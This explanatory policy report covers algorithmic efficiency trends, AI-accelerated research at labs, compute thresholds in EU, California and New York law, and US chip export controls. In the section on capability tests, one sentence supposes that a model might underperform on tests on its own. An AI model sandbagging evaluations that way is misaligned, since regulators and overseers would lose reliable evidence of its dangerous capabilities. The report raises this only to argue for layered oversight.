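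The two research groups draw different policy lessons from fairly similar findings. Sanderson and colleagues stress that progress would continue even if compute stopped growing, because some advances help at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues stress that limiting compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Developers would miss the larger gains that known methods give at greater scale, and they would find new methods harder to recognise, because a method that helps only at scale may look useless in a small test. Both can be true, and the groups disagree mainly about how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing. For mixture-of-experts models, one group estimates a gain of a factor of 7 to 11, and the other at most 2. The 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours behind two companies' models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways, so the lower figure is probably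 closer to the effect of mixture-of-experts alone.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that if much past progress came from growing compute budgets, restricting algorithmic research but not compute would probably not work, because developers would keep gaining efficiency from methods they already have.

### Better data, better engineering or better algorithms

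Byrnes is sceptical of high estimates in general. Leaving aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that progress was about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes finds a total anywhere near that implausible, even allowing for slower progress in the early years.

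Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their top speed, buys more, and finds that the larger cluster reaches only 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They would see this as a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting the same gain twice. Such gains are also limited, since no chip can exceed its top speed. Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models, and Amodei has seen far more evidence than outsiders have, but the argument about double counting doesn't depend on private information.

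Better data may account for a large share of the rest. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters credit algorithms with all the progress that compute doesn't explain, when much of it comes from better training text. He bases this on experience and doesn't give detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability "through better algorithms or data", and acknowledges that the term is a bit misleading.

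Experiments suggest that data plays a moderate role in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the makers of the newest dataset claimed a factor of 10. Byrnes roughly breaks down the savings of nanochat, which matched GPT-2 at 1/600 of the cost, into a factor of 8 from data, 6 from cheaper chips, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. He chose these guesses to multiply to 600, so they show only that his view is consistent with the result.

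Pretraining estimates leave out most of what changed after 2023. Byrnes treats reinforcement learning and long reasoning separately, as new abilities that can't be expressed as efficiency gains. A reader of the first version of his post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that they can be, because a small model with this training matches a much larger one without it. The objection seems right for any task that both models can do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models use considerably more compute for each answer.

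### The cost of running a model

The compute needed to run a model is also falling. Byrnes quotes an estimate from *The Price of Progress* that, for a fixed level of performance, better algorithms cut the cost of running a model about threefold each year. The estimate uses only open models, to exclude changes in sellers' profit margins, and divides out the falling price of hardware. The rate is similar to the old figure for training, but this is a coincidence, because the two can change separately.

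Measures of training efficiency don't capture improvements that make a model faster to use but not to train, such as multi-query attention. Sanderson and colleagues, citing the original paper, report that it made training no faster but cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a twelvefold speedup.

Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in compute needed for a given capability, because better large models make better teachers, and each year a smaller model reaches a level that used to require a larger one. If so, running capable models cheaply depends on somebody continuing to train expensive ones. The price of a high ARC-AGI-2 score fell more than a hundredfold during 2026, but that figure compares a retail price with the cost of renting chips and covers only one benchmark.

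Longer reasoning, by contrast, increases the compute used per answer. A model that writes 60,000 tokens before answering uses a hundred times as much compute as one that writes 600. Total run-time compute can therefore rise even as the compute needed for a fixed result falls steeply, because users move on to harder problems.

### Whether AI is speeding progress up

All these rates describe years when people did nearly all the research. If AI now does a growing share of it, the current rate may be higher. The fullest evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks with access to internal data.

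Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI builds with the Rosetta Stone method. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that the rate of improvement had doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

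Doubling the rate of progress on this index doesn't mean doubling algorithmic efficiency. In the Rosetta Stone data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with about 0.30 coming from better methods and 0.25 from growing compute. If Anthropic's progress had the same split and its compute grew no faster than before, methods would have to supply 0.85 of a doubled total of 1.10. By the earlier equation, the training compute needed for a given capability would then fall by a factor of e^(0.85/0.168), or about 160, each year. This is hard to believe, and suggests that longer reasoning and other changes that the equation counts as better methods contributed a good deal.

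METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but describes this figure as a guess. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But ruling out compute doesn't establish that AI was the cause. When the Rosetta Stone researchers looked for turning points in public data up to 2025, they found that the pace of progress had almost doubled around April 2024, before AI could do much research. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. METR's other evidence, including interviews with about 15 employees, therefore matters a great deal, but outsiders cannot check most of it. METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers.

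Anthropic's own published estimate was slightly lower. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic had chosen 2 as its point of comparison. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

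The amount of code that AI writes is weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instantaneous, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR uses this kind of bottleneck to analyse Anthropic's figures, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If a company's code output grows much more than its research output, it is probably using the extra code on ideas it previously would not have thought worth testing.

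Google DeepMind's experience fits that explanation. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) says the company reported in October 2026 that its progress had not accelerated significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

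Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements are compatible if the term only means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, since that help could be valuable without making the index rise faster. If he meant that progress had accelerated, the October report is the better evidence for the period it covers, because it is based on a measured trend.

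## Compute thresholds in law

Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have each adopted a legal threshold for training compute. Each threshold is a fixed amount, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute as algorithms improve. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore determines how long a threshold covers the models its drafters had in mind.

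### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models, 2025). Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

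A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that the guidelines give procedures for both.

A much lower threshold helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The news site PPC Land reports that the guidelines set it at 10^23 FLOP and list eight example models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly documentation and a copyright policy.

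According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

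California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.

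New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. The version the legislature first passed applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million in compute. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

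The US executive order of October 2023 used the same 10^26 threshold, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025 he signed another order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

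An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on another bill, which would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Both state laws stand unless Congress passes such a bill or a court rules against the states.

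### A filter for deciding which models to examine

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts risk.

Proponents of compute thresholds argue that regulators can measure compute early and easily. Developers plan a large training run in advance, so a regulator can learn the approximate total before the run begins, while nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. A cloud company can check the total without seeing the model's design or data. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold also gets a weaker model, at least with the methods available at the time.

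Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already treats online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it creates, although its size does not prove that it is harmful. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, likewise argues that a compute threshold should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

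On this view, covering a harmless model is a minor error, since the developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls the downside of a registration requirement practically negligible. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. Missing a dangerous model is a much worse error, because the regulator may never examine it. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models.

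### How quickly a fixed line ages

Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a capability that once took C operations takes C / g^t. The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g

| Yearly fall (g) | Evidence for the rate | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 |
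|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | GPT-2-level training in the NanoGPT speedrun, compared with 2019 | 4.9 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues' curves for language models up to 2023 (2.8×, rounded) | 2.1 years | 7.7 × 10^23 |
| 6× | Central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 1.5 × 10^23 |

The speedrun rate is probably too low for this purpose, because some of the largest gains don't show up in small contests. MIRI's headline rate of 60 times a year is probably too high. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall tenfold in under seven months.

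Qwen3.8-Flash-Next provides a rough check. Alibaba published its report on the model two years after the Act entered into force, and the model's estimated pretraining compute is about a twenty-third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. If Flash-Next is at least as capable as a typical 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024, as its test results suggest, the pretraining compute needed for that capability fell at least 23-fold in two years, or about 4.8-fold a year. Part of that fall must come from longer reasoning at run time, and some may come from training on larger models' output.

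The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows as training budgets rise. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that had officially passed 10^25 FLOP, and a few others that probably had. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. The regulator could therefore have far more models to supervise, while other models with the capabilities that originally caused concern fall below the threshold.

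These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Lowering it would keep it tied to the same level of capability, while raising it would reduce the burden on smaller developers and the regulator's staff. Heim and Koessler add that the risk from a given capability can change. For instance, if defences against AI-assisted hacking improve, the same model becomes less dangerous, and the threshold needs to fall more slowly than g implies.

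### Hooker's case against thresholds

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B.

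That comparison exaggerates the saving in compute because it counts only parameters. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, the smaller model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the larger one 3.8 × 10^24. The larger model therefore had 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. A fivefold saving between models released less than a year apart still matters for a fixed legal threshold.

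Hooker also objects that no legislature has justified its number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting the scale at which a particular ability will appear. This is a strong objection to any claim that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP, but a weaker one to using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler describe the choice of number as a choice about how cautious to be. In 2024 the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier, while the American threshold covered only models beyond it.

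A compute threshold applies equally to two models trained with the same compute, even if only one has had safety training. Hooker counts this as a flaw. It is acceptable in a first filter, since a regulator should not take the developer's word that the safety training worked. It would be a serious flaw if the law used compute to decide which models people may release.

In 2024 Hooker pointed out that regulators had not explained how to count FLOP, and asked whether to include every expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's guidelines have since described two methods, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. The standard formula, applied to active parameters, already includes each expert's training on the tokens it receives. Counting all of Flash-Next's experts for every token would include operations that never took place, raising its total from 4.3 × 10^23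 to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

### Efficiency also helps the largest developers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper computation and better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer reach a higher level on the same budget. The developers who spend the most therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread to others.

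Suppose one developer can use 10^24 FLOP and another 10^26. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, they can do what used to take 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, so the larger developer is still a hundredfold ahead. If some gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the larger developer's lead widens.

The argument supports monitoring the largest training runs for new dangers. It is less reassuring about known dangers, because a capability that could help someone attack a power grid doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. If the smaller developer's budget stays fixed and the larger one has used its full 10^26, the smaller one matches that model after ln 100 / ln g years. That is 4.2 years if g is 3 times a year and 2.6 years if it is 6 times. Governments could use this time to prepare defences.

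Open-weight models can shorten the delay, as Alibaba's did for ARC Prize entrants. Regulators cannot use a threshold on new training runs to recall weights people have already downloaded. Pilz, Heim and Brown recognise that dangerous capabilities may eventually be widely available and recommend preparing for that.

### Three systems under the rules

| System | Training compute | EU AI Act | California and New York |
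|---|---|---|---|
| ARC entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | About 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP by Alibaba; perhaps 4 × 10^20 by the entrants | Base model above the general-purpose line but not presumed to pose systemic risk; entrants not providers | Below the line |
| Tiny Recursive Model, trained from scratch | At most 7 × 10^20 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hypothetical frontier model used with 10,000 times its normal run-time compute | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk at any level of use | Below the line at any level of use |

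The entrants would have to train Flash-Next on about 4 trillion more tokens to become providers under the one-third rule. Assuming Frieder's team used ten billion, it reached one four-hundredth of that. Nguyen and Trinh more than doubled the model's score without any fine-tuning, so their version hardly differs from the original under a rule that counts training compute.

Most harmful modifications would be just as hard to catch. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the one-third rule exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model. The Commission intends this, because it wants to spare ordinary businesses the duties of a model developer. But the rule leaves responsibility with the original developer, who has little control over a model once its weights are public.

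Exempting the Tiny Recursive Model makes sense because it used less than a hundredth of the compute at the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and can only solve grid puzzles. A narrow system in another field could still be dangerous, and the revoked American executive order went further than the remaining laws in covering such systems. Its threshold for biological models would have covered xTrimoPGLM, a protein model trained with six times that much compute. SB 53 covers only models with broad training data and general output, so it excludes specialised biological models of any size.

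Restoring a compute threshold for biological models might not help much. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data under half of the total, and that the models above it did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether scaling laws hold well enough for biological tools. These tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, so a threshold low enough to be useful would cover many laboratories. Rules on particular uses, such as ordering DNA, would probably address this risk better.

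### Run-time compute and the training line

The hypothetical frontier model in the table shows a different gap. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that longer reasoning could break the whole approach, because a user can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Ord suggests this rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra run-time compute

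A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the run-time compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. With the same increase, the model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 300 times the California threshold, but the law would still not cover it.

This rule is only a rough average. Extra run-time compute helped Kimi K3 far more on ARC-AGI-2 than it helped the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1. Ord expects such differences because many methods reach a plateau, and extra reasoning helps most when the answer is easy to verify.

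Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Heim and Koessler wrote that improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about one order of magnitude lower as a safety margin. Ord's example would require a margin of nearly three orders of magnitude. Later results support Ord's concern for checkable tasks such as mathematics and programming, but less clearly for other tasks.

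If the legal total included run-time compute, the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and its developer cannot know how much compute each customer will use. Ord considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to reason at length. By 2026 most leading models were trained this way, so the lower threshold would in practice have become the main one.

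Cost gives some protection, because few people could routinely spend thousands of dollars per task, as OpenAI did when it ran the o3 preview at its larger setting. But a criminal might need to run a model that way only once.

More run-time compute counts toward the legal thresholds when developers use it to improve the next model. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning, and a recital to the EU Act includes the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14%, in the large models they knew of. If a developer now uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, counting only pretraining would miss half the total. The broader legal definitions are safer, but they still omit the compute used to train a teacher model when a developer distils that model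 into a smaller one.

### Moving lines, capability tests and large developers

The EU Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms, unlike cheaper chips, are a good reason to lower the threshold. But lowering it as fast as algorithms improve would soon make it unworkable. If it had fallen sixfold each year since August 2024, it would now be 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, barely above the level at which a model counts as general-purpose. Rules designed for a handful of models would apply to almost all general-purpose models.

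Hooker would replace the fixed number with a ranking. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures, including tests for specific dangers. The EU's threshold for being at risk of poverty is also relative, set at 60% of the median income. Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker led, also recommends dynamic thresholds in its policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds*.

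A ranking would keep the threshold from becoming obsolete, but it compares models only with their contemporaries. A model that could help someone make a weapon would drop out of the top tenth as better ones appeared, without becoming any safer. Developers would also struggle to predict a model's rank before training it. Setting the threshold a fixed distance below the largest known training run would make planning easier, but it would also stop covering older models as newer ones appeared.

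The EU's designation power has a related weakness because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a model a year behind the frontier may not qualify, even if it is dangerous.

Capability tests address the danger more directly. They could identify a model like Flash-Next, which performs far better than its training compute would have implied in 2024. But a regulator can run them only after training, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability, since a different prompt might bring it out. Developers could also design a model to underperform, or a model might do so on its own. These are good reasons to keep a compute filter for planned training runs and add tests for finished models that fall below its threshold, starting with widely used open-weight models. Public benchmarks are cheap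 enough to run that their scores could serve as a second filter.

Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency tripled each year for two years, Flash-Next's 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP would count as 3.9 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. If it grew sixfold each year, the figure would be 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold, so the legal result would depend on which estimate a court accepted. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use this measure for now.

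Rules aimed at large developers avoid the problem, because better algorithms don't reduce a company's revenue. They also fit the argument that the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes New York's $500 million revenue threshold as one of the limits on the law's coverage. But neither state relies on company size alone, so a developer with billions in revenue has no duties under these laws for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. To fix that, legislators would have to regulate every model a large developer trains, or at least the most capable ones.

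Revenue is also a poor measure of a young company. According to the legal news site Mondaq, New York's original text defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, which would have included a well-funded start-up with no sales. The original text also covered some smaller models with capabilities similar to a frontier model's, if their compute cost more than $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the present threshold. California's definition, which the final New York law follows, has no clause covering these smaller models.

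Compute thresholds don't have to address every harm, since most law applies regardless of compute. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A court can decide whether a company misled the public without knowing how much compute it used to train its models. But such cases usually come after the alleged conduct, and they work much better against a company that the state can find and that can pay than against an anonymous person who has modified a downloaded model.

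## Export controls on chips

Unlike compute thresholds, export controls restrict developers' access to chips. The United States has used these controls since October 2022 to limit what Chinese companies can train and run. Better algorithms weaken the controls too, because Chinese developers can do more each year with the chips they have. When the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a very low training cost for a strong model in December 2024, many people took it as a sign that the controls had failed.

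### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, rates chips by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed for AI arithmetic but reduced the bandwidth between chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year.

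BIS then changed the criteria to cover the H800. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the 2023 rule also exempted chips for consumer applications and, to limit circumvention, required licences for sales to certain foreign-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

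President Trump later loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the number of the same chips sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample.

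Few H200s reached China at first. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then China was also limiting imports. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

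AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that as of November NVIDIA had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The stockpile and the sales figure are hard to reconcile, since 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a fraction of the normal price. NVIDIA may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. Either way, Beijing was keeping H200s that Washington had approved out of the mainland.

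### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese companies can also get restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips, but said the company had complied with the law (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 1.2 million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, which use more power. Any estimate of a secret trade could be far off, but even a tenth of this amount would be 60 times as many chips as DeepSeek used for its best-known model.

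Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips and rented the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 on suspicion that it diverted chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

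*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt from this requirement, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

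Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s. The four L4s in an ARC Prize session have a combined TPP of about 7,700, less than 1/1,500 of the threshold.

The rule may not be final in practice. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping met on the day it took effect and left their disputes over AI chips unresolved.

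### What DeepSeek V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a training time of 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is $5.576 million. The company used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so training took about 57 days.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula:

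6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's estimated training compute is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and agrees well with the reported chip-hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, which implies about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the H800's top 16-bit speed. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so there is no reason to suspect that DeepSeek hid chips used in the final run.

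The $5.6 million figure is much less useful for estimating what it takes to build such a model. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for two months. Buying 2,048 of them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost about $60 million. Alibaba's published design experiments for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next used about half as much compute as the model's pretraining. If DeepSeek's experiments used a similar proportion, they would add 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

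DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, by further training V3. In a *Nature* paper that September, the company reported that this additional training took 147,000 H800-hours and cost $294,000. Including V3's training brings the total to about $5.9 million before any research costs. Some reports mistakenly gave $294,000 as the cost of the whole model. DeepSeek also acknowledged that V3's web training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1 may have benefited indirectly from compute that OpenAI paid for, though nobody has measured by how much.

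### Two efficiency methods

One of DeepSeek's methods made up for the slow links between H800 chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are on different chips, so the chips constantly send tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the arithmetic, so a chip that calculated first and then exchanged data would be idle half the time.

DeepSeek therefore arranged the work so that a chip exchanges data for one batch of text while it calculates another. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle the traffic. The arithmetic takes about 1.18 seconds on the remaining 112 units, but the chip spends little time waiting for data, so a step that would have taken 2 seconds takes about 1.2. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slower network between servers. Engineers can use the same methods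 on H100s, but DeepSeek had an unusually strong reason to develop them because its chips had weaker links.

The other method, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the key-value cache. Ordinary attention in a network of V3's shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. DeepSeek's version stores a compressed summary of 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs from that:

| | Ordinary attention | DeepSeek's version |
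|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token per layer | 32,768 | 576 |
| Memory for one token, all layers | 4 megabytes | 70 kilobytes |
| Memory for 100,000 tokens | 400 gigabytes | 7 gigabytes |

The real advantage over competitors was smaller, because many had already shrunk the cache in other ways. Still, a smaller cache lets one chip serve more users at once, which is valuable to a company with few chips.

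This method is weak evidence that the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency. The H800 has as much memory as the H100, and every company that runs large models wants to save memory. DeepSeek would have had good reason to develop the method even without the controls.

### Chinese models in 2026

The strongest Chinese open-weight model at the end of 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model keeps the 2.8-trillion-parameter base of its predecessor, Kimi K3, and adds substantially more reinforcement learning. *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the number of active parameters at about 104 billion per token, nearly three times as many as V3 has.

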